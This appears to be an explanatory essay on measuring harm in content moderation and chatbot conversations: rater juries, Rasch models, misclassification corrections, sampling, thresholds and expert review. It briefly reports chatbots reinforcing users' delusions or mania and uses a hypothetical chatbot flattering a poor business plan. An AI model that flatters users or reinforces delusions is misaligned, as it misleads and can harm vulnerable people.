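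Gordon and colleagues trained their system on 107,620 comments, each with five toxicity ratings from 0 to 4. On new comments, its predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that makes one prediction for everybody. A version given people's groups but not their individual identities was off by 0.81, so about two-thirds of the improvement came from identifying individual raters. Some of that gain may only reflect the system learning who tends to give high ratings.

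The researchers also asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries for an imaginary platform, and could analyse the choices of 16. The annotators behind the original ratings were 74% White. The moderators' juries gave non-White people 2.9 times as much representation as that group had, and changed 14% of the verdicts. The choice of jury therefore matters, but the study had no separate measure of harm to show whether the new verdicts were better. The jurors' votes are also predictions based on real people's earlier ratings, so the whole jury may miss a slur that appears after those ratings were given.

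### Strict and lenient raters

Choosing a jury changes whose ratings count, but each juror still uses the scale in their own way. The many-facet Rasch model, an extension of work by the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, estimates how bad each comment is and how readily each rater gives high ratings at the same time:

$$\ln\frac{P_{nijk}}{P_{nij(k-1)}} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_k$$

The left side is the log-odds that rater $j$, answering question $i$ about comment $n$, gives the rating $k$ instead of the rating one step lower. A higher $\theta_n$, the comment's hatefulness, makes the higher rating more likely, while higher values of the other three terms make it less likely because they are subtracted. $\delta_i$ is the difficulty of the question. For example, a comment has to be much worse to count as a call for genocide than as an insult. $\alpha_j$ is the rater's threshold,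 which is high for people who are slow to call anything hateful. $\tau_k$ is the difficulty of the step between ratings, such as the one from "somewhat" to "very".

Researchers usually call $\alpha_j$ the rater's "severity", meaning a tendency to give low marks, as a severe examiner does. The term is easy to misread here because a low mark means "not hateful", so a rater with high severity is lenient towards the comment.

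Suppose Ruth and Sam read a comment whose hatefulness is 1. Ruth has a threshold of −1 and Sam has a threshold of +1. They answer one question of difficulty 0, rating the comment 0 ("not hateful"), 1 ("somewhat") or 2 ("very"). The step up to 1 has a difficulty of −1, and the step up to 2 has a difficulty of +1.

| | Log-odds of 1 over 0 | Log-odds of 2 over 1 | Chance of 0, 1 and 2 | Average rating |
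|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 1 − 0 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 1 − 0 + 1 − 1 = 1 | 1%, 27%, 72% | 1.7 |
| Sam | 1 − 0 − 1 + 1 = 1 | 1 − 0 − 1 − 1 = −1 | 21%, 58%, 21% | 1.0 |

The model can also estimate how hateful a comment is from its ratings. Suppose Ruth alone rates comment A, Sam alone rates comment B, and both answer "somewhat". Averaging the ratings would give both comments the same score. The model instead estimates each comment's hatefulness as the level at which its rater's expected answer would be 1, which is −1 for Ruth and +1 for Sam. Comment B is therefore probably much worse, because a comment has to be more hateful for Sam to answer "somewhat" than for Ruth to.

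This works only if the raters' thresholds are known, and estimating them requires overlap in the comments they rate. If Ruth and Sam never rated the same comments, and no chain of other raters connected them, nobody could tell whether Ruth was strict or had been given nastier comments.

### The Measuring Hate Speech project

Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, applied the model to 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. They recruited 11,143 American crowdworkers and gave each of them 26 comments. Six came from a small reference set that hundreds of other people rated, and about four people rated each of the rest. The overlap connected all the raters in one network.

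For comments about an identity group, such as a race or religion, crowdworkers answered ten questions, including whether the comment was disrespectful, dehumanised people or called for violence. *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning* (2020), the project's first paper, gives each question's estimated difficulty, including 0.61 for dehumanisation, 2.22 for violence and 3.11 for genocide. If a comment's hatefulness is 2.22, a rater with a threshold of 0 has an 83% chance of saying it dehumanises people, a 50% chance of saying it supports violence and a 29% chance of saying it supports genocide.

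The results also led the researchers to correct their theory. Their example of a supportive message scored −2.99, which is further from hate speech than the −0.82 scored by their example of counterspeech, meaning a reply that challenges hate. They had expected counterspeech to be further away, and the later version of the paper reverses the order of the two categories.

The comments' scores had a reliability of 0.94. Yet *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) reports that annotators agreed poorly on individual questions, with alphas below 0.5 on all ten. Both results can be true because, under the model, Ruth and Sam ought to disagree, and each only needs to be consistent. But the 0.94 holds only if the model describes the raters correctly.

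One reason for doubt is that the model gives each person a single threshold for every kind of comment. Someone may tolerate most insults but react strongly to antisemitic ones. Sachdeva and colleagues cite an analysis of the same data in which annotators were more likely to see hate in comments about groups they belonged to. The model corrects for a general habit of giving high ratings, but it treats stronger reactions to particular kinds of comments as noise unless somebody tests for them.

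The researchers also removed raters whose answers were too erratic, too fast or otherwise suspect, which left 8,472 people. Most of those removed were probably careless. But a sincere rater with unusual reactions could also look erratic, so this filtering may exclude some of the people whose views differ most from the average.

The model also cannot correct for a slur that no rater recognises. The project reduced this problem by underlining known slurs and showing raters a note about the group each one might target, but this helps only with slurs already in the dictionary.

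### Students, crowdworkers and a language model

For *MetaHarm*, Jo and Wojcieszak (2025) had "domain experts", crowdworkers and a language model judge the same 19,422 YouTube videos. The experts were ten students of communication and digital media whom the researchers trained on a list of harms. Three experienced but untrained crowdworkers judged each video. The language model, GPT-4-Turbo (released in 2023), judged each video three times.

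| Labeller | Harmful | Harmless | Most frequent type of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained students | 77.8% | 17.0% | Clickbait |
| Crowdworkers | 65.2% | 22.6% | Misinformation |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 54.0% | 40.3% | Misinformation |

The remaining videos were no longer available or had no clear majority. These percentages don't describe YouTube as a whole, because the researchers searched for videos likely to be harmful.

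The three labellers agreed that 26.3% of the videos were harmful and 3.0% were harmless. Jo and Wojcieszak offer the videos that all three called harmful as ground truth, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If each labeller had ignored the videos and said "harmful" at random, at the same rate as before, all three would still have said it for about 27% of the videos (0.778 × 0.652 × 0.540).

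GPT-4-Turbo agreed with the students more than the crowdworkers did. On a measure where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means a perfect match, the model scored 0.70 and the crowdworkers 0.52. But the students' labels aren't a reliable standard, because most of the videos were judged by only one student. The list of harms they had learned is also broad, and includes videos of people playing online games, which it classes as addictive. Someone who knows the list well will call such a video harmful, while someone relying on common sense may not, so part of the gap may come from training in an unusual rule.

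The labellers also saw different things. GPT-4-Turbo got 14 still frames, a thumbnail and text such as the title and transcript, so it couldn't hear a threatening tone of voice. Crowdworkers could watch the videos, but they spent a median of about 18 minutes on a batch of 25, or 44 seconds per video. Agreement among crowdworkers was low, with an alpha of 0.21, compared with 0.78 across three runs of GPT-4-Turbo. Runs of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, though, so their agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems.

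AI labellers can make mistakes that a person would find odd. *HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested nearly 20 automatic ways of judging whether a chatbot's reply is harmful. Judges built on language models tended to overrate the harm in replies that cheerfully agreed to a dangerous request but contained nothing useful. Two much older methods, which compare the reply's wording with a known harmful answer, did better, but a developer labelling new material would have no such answer.

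### Asking the public

Companies normally choose their labellers in private. *Crowdsourcing annotations for harmful content classifiers* (Chakraborti, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2024), a report for the intergovernmental Global Partnership on AI, proposes a public alternative for political content. A representative sample of people in a region would label a single training set, and every social network operating there would use it. Outsiders could then inspect the labels and compare the companies' classifiers on the same test.

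Annotators would choose whether a platform should remove each item, show it to fewer people, leave it alone or show it to more people. The classifier would learn the whole spread of answers instead of the majority's choice, and platforms could be more lenient where people disagreed.

In a pilot in India, 17 people labelled 333 tweets from the 2019 general election. Most of the annotators found 15 of the tweets unclassifiable. They all gave the same answer for only 39 of the other 318, while for 109, at least one person wanted the tweet removed and another wanted it promoted. A single careless click can put a tweet in that last group, so the figure of 109 probably exaggerates the conflict. The annotators were also far from representative, since all were graduates or students.

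The researchers then trained three classifiers on an existing hate-speech collection and adapted them to the new labels. The best one chose among the four actions with 78% accuracy. They describe their approach as using soft labels, but accuracy only measures how often a classifier picks the right single answer. A classifier could score well and still predict that people would agree almost unanimously about a tweet that splits them evenly. A better test would compare its predicted proportions with those from a new group of annotators.

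Chakraborti and colleagues also asked 25 people which of two tweets was more hateful. Such comparisons avoid differences in how people use a rating scale, but they need a lot of data. When annotators compared every possible pair among ten tweets, the ranking correlated with the earlier labels at 0.64. When most tweets appeared in only one or a few pairs, the correlation was 0.02.

Labelling by action makes annotators weigh free speech against harm, as the researchers intended. But it also merges answers that the newspaper would want to keep apart. An annotator who chooses "Leave it alone" may think the tweet is harmless, or may think it is vicious but that people should be free to post it.

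### Which errors remain

| Method | Error it removes | Error it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Written rule | Differences in annotators' personal standards | Gaps and bad judgments in the rule |
| Majority vote | Occasional slips | Mistakes most annotators share, and harms only a minority notices |
| Soft label | False certainty about divisive items | Careless answers that look like dissent |
| Jury learning | An accidental mix of annotators | Wrong predictions about jurors, and a poor choice of jury |
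| Rasch model | Fixed habits of giving high or low ratings | Reactions to particular topics, and shared ignorance |
| Public curation | A company's private choice of labellers | Prejudices that the public shares |

The newspaper can combine several of these methods if it keeps the individual answers. It can calculate a majority, a soft label or a Rasch score from ten stored ratings, and try a different jury next year, but it can't do any of this if it has stored only the label "not harmful". It should therefore store each answer with an anonymous code for the annotator, the exact wording of the question, the date, and any rule the annotator applied. The code matters most, because without it nobody can tell whether the three people who objected to the remark about women also object to everything else.

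## How should a classifier act when reports and other evidence conflict?

A newspaper that stores each kind of answer separately will find that they often disagree. A reader may report distress over a comment that an expert considers harmless, or an expert may find harm that nobody reported. Chatbot developers face the same conflicts in far greater numbers. The right response depends on how common each kind of conflict is and how serious each mistake would be.

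### One hundred thousand conversations

Suppose people have 100,000 conversations with a chatbot in a week, and 2% of them are harmful. People report distress after 40% of the harmful conversations and 5% of the harmless ones.

| | Distress reported | Not reported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 800 | 1,200 | 2,000 |
| Harmless | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |
| Total | 5,700 | 94,300 | 100,000 |

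A harmful conversation is eight times as likely as a harmless one to draw a report. But harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones by 49 to 1, so only 800 of the 5,700 reports (14%) come from harmful conversations. Another 1,200 harmful conversations go unreported.

Doctors face the same arithmetic when they test for a rare disease. A test's sensitivity, $s$, is the share of true cases it detects, and its specificity, $c$, is the share of healthy people it correctly clears. If a share $\pi$ of people have the disease, *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the share of positive results that are correct as

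$$\frac{s\pi}{s\pi + (1-c)(1-\pi)}$$

Distress reports work like a test for harm with a sensitivity of 0.40 and a specificity of 0.95. If 2% of cases involve harm, Bayes' rule gives a 14% probability (0.008/0.057) that a case with a distress report involves harm.

If a developer trains a classifier on these reports and it learns to predict them perfectly, it will flag the same 5,700 conversations and score 100% on a test that uses reports as ground truth. But it will miss 60% of the harms, and 86% of its flags will be false alarms. It will be right about harm in 93.9% of conversations, whereas a program that never flagged anything would be right in about 98%.

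### Working back to the 2%

The developer sees that 5.7% of conversations draw reports and wants to know how many are harmful. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. The report rate, $r$, combines correct reports and false alarms:

$$r = s\pi + (1-c)(1-\pi)$$

Solving for $\pi$ gives

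$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{r + c - 1}{s + c - 1} = \frac{0.057 + 0.95 - 1}{0.40 + 0.95 - 1} = \frac{0.007}{0.35} = 0.02$$

This recovers the 2%, although it doesn't show which conversations were harmful.

The result depends heavily on the specificity. If the developer believed it was 0.96 instead of 0.95, the estimate would rise to 4.7%. At 0.94 the estimate would be −0.9%, which is impossible and would at least show that one of the assumed rates was wrong. Edwards and colleagues' example has the same weakness. In a survey in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) had a positive rapid test for HIV. The correction lowered the estimate to 2.4%, but its standard error was 3.7 percentage points because the specificity came from tests on only 32 uninfected people.

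The correction also fails if people stop reporting. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations in which an automated check flagged no defects. A check that misses most defects may flag none because there are none or because it missed them all, and there is no formula for determining which.

A subtler failure occurs when some people report more readily than others. Suppose two groups each contribute half of the 100,000 conversations, and 2% of each group's conversations are harmful. Group A reports 60% of its harmful conversations and group B reports 20%, perhaps because its members have learned not to complain, like the widows of Singur. The overall figures are the same as before.

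| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reports about harmful conversations | 600 | 200 |
| Reports about harmless conversations | 2,450 | 2,450 |
| Report rate | 6.1% | 5.3% |
| Estimated harm, using 40% for both groups | 3.1% | 0.9% |
| Estimated harm, using each group's own rate | 2.0% | 2.0% |

Assuming the same sensitivity for both groups makes group A seem to suffer more than three times as much harm as group B. The two errors cancel in the total only while the groups stay the same size. If group B grew to three-quarters of all conversations, the overall estimate would fall to 1.4%, and the developer might wrongly conclude that harm had decreased.

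Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that a shared correction can even reverse a comparison. An AI judge graded two language models' answers to biology questions and was much better at spotting mistakes in one model's answers than in the other's. When the correction assumed the same error rates for both, the more accurate model came out clearly worse. Fiedler recommends first calculating $s + c - 1$ for each model. The estimate is unstable if the value is low, and the models shouldn't share a correction if their values differ greatly. In the chatbot example, the value is 0.55 for group A and 0.15 for group B.

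### Reading a random sample

The developer can learn the groups' reporting rates only by checking conversations that nobody reported. Suppose experts review 1,000 conversations chosen at random. They should find about 20 harms, 12 of them unreported. The 95% confidence interval for the overall harm rate is about 2% plus or minus 0.9 points. If the developer instead used these reviews to estimate the reporting rates and then applied Rogan and Gladen's formula, the margin would be about 4 points. The formula subtracts two similar numbers, 5.7% and 5%, so a small error in either greatly changes the result.

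Reports can still improve the sample's estimate slightly. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced a way to combine a few trusted labels with many cheap predictions. With a tuning factor $\lambda$, described in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate can be written as

$$\hat{\pi} = \bar{Z} + \lambda(\bar{g}_{\text{rest}} - \bar{g}_{\text{sample}})$$

$\bar{Z}$ is the share of the sample that experts call harmful, and $\bar{g}$ is the average prediction, in the sample or in the remaining conversations. The prediction here is whether someone reported distress. Suppose the experts find 22 harms in a sample that contains 65 reports instead of the usual 57. The sample was probably slightly worse than average, so the formula lowers the estimate. With $\lambda = 0.13$, the estimate is 2.2% + 0.13 × (5.7% − 6.5%), or 2.1%.

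The choice of $\lambda$ matters because reports predict harm so poorly. The best value here is about 0.13, and even then 1,000 reviews combined with the reports are only as precise as about 1,050 reviews alone. With $\lambda = 1$, the estimate would still be unbiased, but the margin of error would grow from 0.9 to 1.5 points. If the reports were replaced by a classifier whose predictions correlated at 0.8 with the experts' verdicts, the same 1,000 reviews would be as precise as about 2,700 alone. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that the predictions must not depend on the data used for the estimate, so the developer can't train the classifier on the same 1,000 reviews.

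Pinterest, an image-sharing site, already samples in this way. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe a system that has run daily for more than a year. They didn't want to rely on reports because many harms go unreported and some users don't report forbidden material they sought out. Their estimates of how often users saw rule-breaking posts correlated only weakly with confirmed reports.

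A purely random sample would contain few violations, so Pinterest's system is more likely to pick popular and suspicious-looking posts. It then weights each post by the inverse of its chance of selection, so a post with a 1 in 1,000 chance counts as 1,000 posts. The selection raised the share of violations in the samples 6- to 11-fold, and the weighting kept the estimates unbiased. But favouring suspicious posts too strongly can make the estimates less precise. In a simulation, an extreme setting made the confidence interval 2.9 times as wide as a moderate one did, because a few unlikely picks had very large weights.

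Even an expert who reads the whole conversation will miss some harms. A reviewer might find the café owner's plan sensible, so the developer would also need to ask a random sample of users months later what happened to them. Some won't answer, and those who have lost their savings may be especially hard to reach. Edwards and colleagues faced a similar problem when 19 of 244 women refused the HIV test. They gave more weight to tested women who resembled the refusers in age, education and other characteristics. That works only if the refusers don't differ from them in some other way that matters.

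### Separate outputs for distress and harm

A classifier can give two scores, one for the chance that someone feels distressed and one for the chance of harm. The developer would train the first on people's reports of their own feelings and the second on reviews and later outcomes. A report would then count as evidence of harm rather than as ground truth for it.

The odds of harm in a random conversation are 2 to 98. A report is eight times as likely after a harmful conversation as after a harmless one, so it raises the odds to 16 to 98, or a 14% chance. Without a report, the chance falls only from 2% to 1.3%. If the chance of harm based on the transcript alone is 10%, a report raises it to 47%, provided that people's tendency to report doesn't depend on the same features of the transcript that the 10% estimate is based on.

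Suppose a classifier scores the honest answer about the café's rent at 70% for distress and 3% for harm, and the flattering answer at 2% and 30%. A developer who averaged each answer's two scores would rank the honest answer as worse. Separately, the scores suggest that the chatbot should break the bad news more gently and check its sums before praising a business plan.

### When is 14% enough?

Suppose acting on a harmless conversation costs $F$ and failing to act on a harmful one costs $M$. If the chance of harm is $p$, acting has an expected cost of $(1-p)F$ and doing nothing has an expected cost of $pM$. Acting is cheaper when

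$$p > \frac{F}{F + M}$$

The threshold therefore depends on the action. An unwanted offer of help is a minor annoyance, but a missed chance to help may be serious. If a miss is nine times as bad as an unwanted offer, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. Removing an answer that someone needs is worse than an unwanted offer. If it is as bad as leaving a harmful answer in place, the threshold is 50%.

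| Action | Threshold | Cost of acting on all 5,700 reports | Cost of ignoring them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer help (a miss costs 9, a false alarm 1) | 10% | 4,900 | 7,200 |
| Remove the answer (each costs 1) | 50% | 4,900 | 800 |

At 14%, a report justifies an offer of help but not removal.

The first conclusion is sensitive to its assumptions. If help works only half the time, acting prevents only half the harm of a miss, so the threshold rises to 1/(1 + 4.5), or 18%, and a report alone would no longer be enough. The weights given to misses and false alarms are also value judgments, and a developer who gives false alarms no weight will end up with a chatbot that refuses harmless requests.

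The threshold applies to the chance of harm, so a score from a classifier trained on reports can't be used directly. A score of 0.6 means a 60% chance that someone will complain. A developer who read it as a 60% chance of harm would remove the answer by mistake.

A single threshold can also treat groups unequally when they report differently. In group A, 20% of reports concern harm, compared with 7.5% in group B, though both groups suffer equally. With a 10% threshold, the classifier would offer help to people who report distress in group A but not in group B. The developer could reduce this gap by also using evidence from the transcript, which doesn't depend on people's willingness to complain.

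### Clinicians as reviewers

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the largest published effort to use expert reviewers for chatbot conversations. More than 170 clinicians wrote ideal answers, gave advice and rated the safety of responses. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed over 1,800 responses about serious mental health situations and found that a new GPT-5 model gave 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o.

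The clinicians agreed with each other on 71% to 77% of responses, which is a kappa of roughly 0.42 to 0.54 if about half the responses were undesirable. Their verdicts are therefore noisy labels too. The clinicians judged what the chatbot wrote and didn't follow up with users, so the results don't show how many people suffered less harm.

OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. At that rate, if a detector caught 90% of these users and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, only about 12% of the people it flagged would have shown such signs. That accuracy would justify showing flagged users a helpline number but not locking their accounts.

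OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes temporary notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. Together with related training, the notes improved safe responses in difficult multi-conversation tests by 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for harm to others. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between responses with and without the notes. This suggests that the notes don't cause many false alarms, but it also means that ordinary ratings would not have revealed the safety improvement. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (September 2026) extends the testing beyond emergencies to situations such as everyday stress and difficult relationships, with help from more than 80 licensed experts.

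Outside researchers have also begun to check these systems. In August 2026, Transluce, an AI evaluation organisation, published results from over 50,000 simulated conversations between people in crisis and 77 versions of chatbots. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o and two other older models. More than 30 clinical experts helped define the 14 behaviours that Transluce measured, but the effects on people in crisis are well understood for only half of these behaviours. For the rest, such as helping with fiction that may be about the user's own suicide, experts can't yet say with confidence what counts as harm.

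Recognising distress is also of little use if no action follows. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, reports that parents' accounts received no alerts when testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new linked accounts.

Expert agreement depends heavily on the instructions. In *VERA-MH* (2026), clinicians rated simulated conversations about suicide risk using carefully revised questions and reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.77. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), an AI judge used the same questions, and its agreement with the clinicians' consensus was 0.81. But the three psychiatrists studied by Jafari and colleagues also shared a set of instructions, and they barely agreed. Each consistently applied a different clinical philosophy, so more ratings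 wouldn't average out their differences. Clear questions can make reviewers consistent, but that consistency doesn't establish which philosophy the questions should follow.

### Classifiers that read the rules

A developer can also leave reports out and ask a model to apply a written rule. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) introduced two open-weight models that do this. The user supplies a policy and some text, and the model reasons about whether the text violates the policy. The newspaper could add a rule against publishing someone's address just by editing the policy, without collecting thousands of new labels.

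OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the models when a subject is too subtle for a small classifier, when developers lack examples to train one, or when a well-explained label matters more than speed. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reported that the larger model scored 46.3% on OpenAI's internal test with several policies, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5. Such scores can understate accuracy on individual policies. If a test counted an item as correct only when a model got all six of its policies right, a model that was 88% accurate on each would score about 46%.

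As of 2026, Pinterest uses a general-purpose AI model to label the daily samples against written policies, and people check a random portion. On test posts that specialists had already labelled, the model's accuracy was within about 3% of human reviewers'. But small errors matter when violations are rare. If one view in 1,000 goes to a post that breaks a rule, and the model wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others, about half its flags will be wrong. Pinterest therefore applies the Rogan-Gladen correction once the false alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured violation rate. It uses the labels only to measure violations and doesn't remove posts based on them.

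These classifiers don't inherit people's reluctance to complain, but they do inherit every gap in the policy.

### Meta's two sets of numbers

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has measured harm both by estimating how often people view posts that break its rules (prevalence) and by asking users about their experiences. In 2021, it asked a random sample of Instagram users about 22 kinds of bad experience, and 51.6% of respondents said that in the previous seven days they had had at least one of those they were asked about. The list included app crashes and seeing too many adverts, so this figure isn't a rate of harm.

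Claims Journal's *Meta Survey Found 19% of Young Teens on Instagram Report Unwanted Nude* (2026) reports that 19% of young teenagers in a Meta survey said they had seen nude or sexual images they didn't want to see. The result became public in February 2026. In a court deposition, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic". A Meta spokesman pointed out that the figure came from a survey, not a review of posts.

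A low prevalence of harmful images wouldn't contradict a survey in which many teenagers report seeing them, because prevalence counts views and the survey counts people. If one view in 10,000 shows such an image and a teenager sees 2,000 posts in a week, the chance of seeing at least one is $1 - 0.9999^{2000}$, or 18%. The two measures can also cover different events. Most people who reported unwanted sexual advances said the advances came through private messages, where a review of posts wouldn't find them.

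Arturo Béjar, who had worked on user safety at Meta, thought the gap showed that the company's definitions of harm were wrong. In *His Job Was to Make Instagram Safe for Teens* (2023), he and a colleague say that managers who had built careers on lowering prevalence resisted the survey's findings. Meta denied any conflict and said it acted on both measures.

When a platform's rules change, surveys can detect discomfort that prevalence figures miss. Meta loosened its policy on hateful conduct in January 2025, and a post that the new rules allow drops out of the prevalence count even if it upsets people as much as before. Later that year, 404 Media's *Meta Users Feel Less Safe Since It Weakened 'Hateful Conduct' Policy* reported on a survey by advocacy groups of 7,000 users from groups such as ethnic and sexual minorities, most of whom said they felt less safe. People who were angry about the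 change may have been more likely to answer, so the survey is weak evidence of how many users felt less safe.

The 2021 survey also included a comparison group of users who had not received some recent product changes. Users who had received the changes were less likely to report seeing violent or disturbing images that bothered them. Meta could therefore tell whether the changes had helped without deciding whether each complaint was justified.

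### Can experts bring back the neglect?

Patients' pain reports helped reveal damage in arthritic knees that radiologists' grades had missed. A developer who had changed those reports to match the grades would have erased evidence of that damage. A panel of clinicians could make the same mistake when reviewing distress reports from people whose lives they know little about.

The statistical methods can't correct for harms that the reviewers miss. Prediction-powered inference estimates how the reviewers would label all 100,000 conversations. If they fail to recognise 500 of the 2,000 harms, the estimate will settle at 1.5% instead of the true 2%, and a larger sample will narrow the interval without correcting the error.

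Treating reports as final would miss the harms that people don't report, though. Group B left 800 of its 1,000 harms unreported, and only someone else's check could find them. So the objection is a reason to test the experts, which the developer can do by looking for patterns among the 4,900 reports that reviewers reject. If many come from one group and concern the same phrase, members of that group could review them again without seeing the first verdict.

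Later outcomes provide a stronger test, but people who report distress may already have been worse off, so simply comparing them with other users would mislead. The developer could offer help to a random half of the people whose reports the reviewers rejected. If that half were sleeping better or had lost less money than the other half two months later, the reviewers had probably overlooked a real need, though not necessarily one the chatbot caused.

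A developer can sometimes make a decision even when reviewers disagree. Suppose the strictest reviewer thinks 11% of reports concern harm and the most lenient thinks 20%. Both estimates are above the 10% threshold for offering help and well below the 50% threshold for removal. The developer needs to settle which reviewer is right only when their estimates fall on opposite sides of a threshold.
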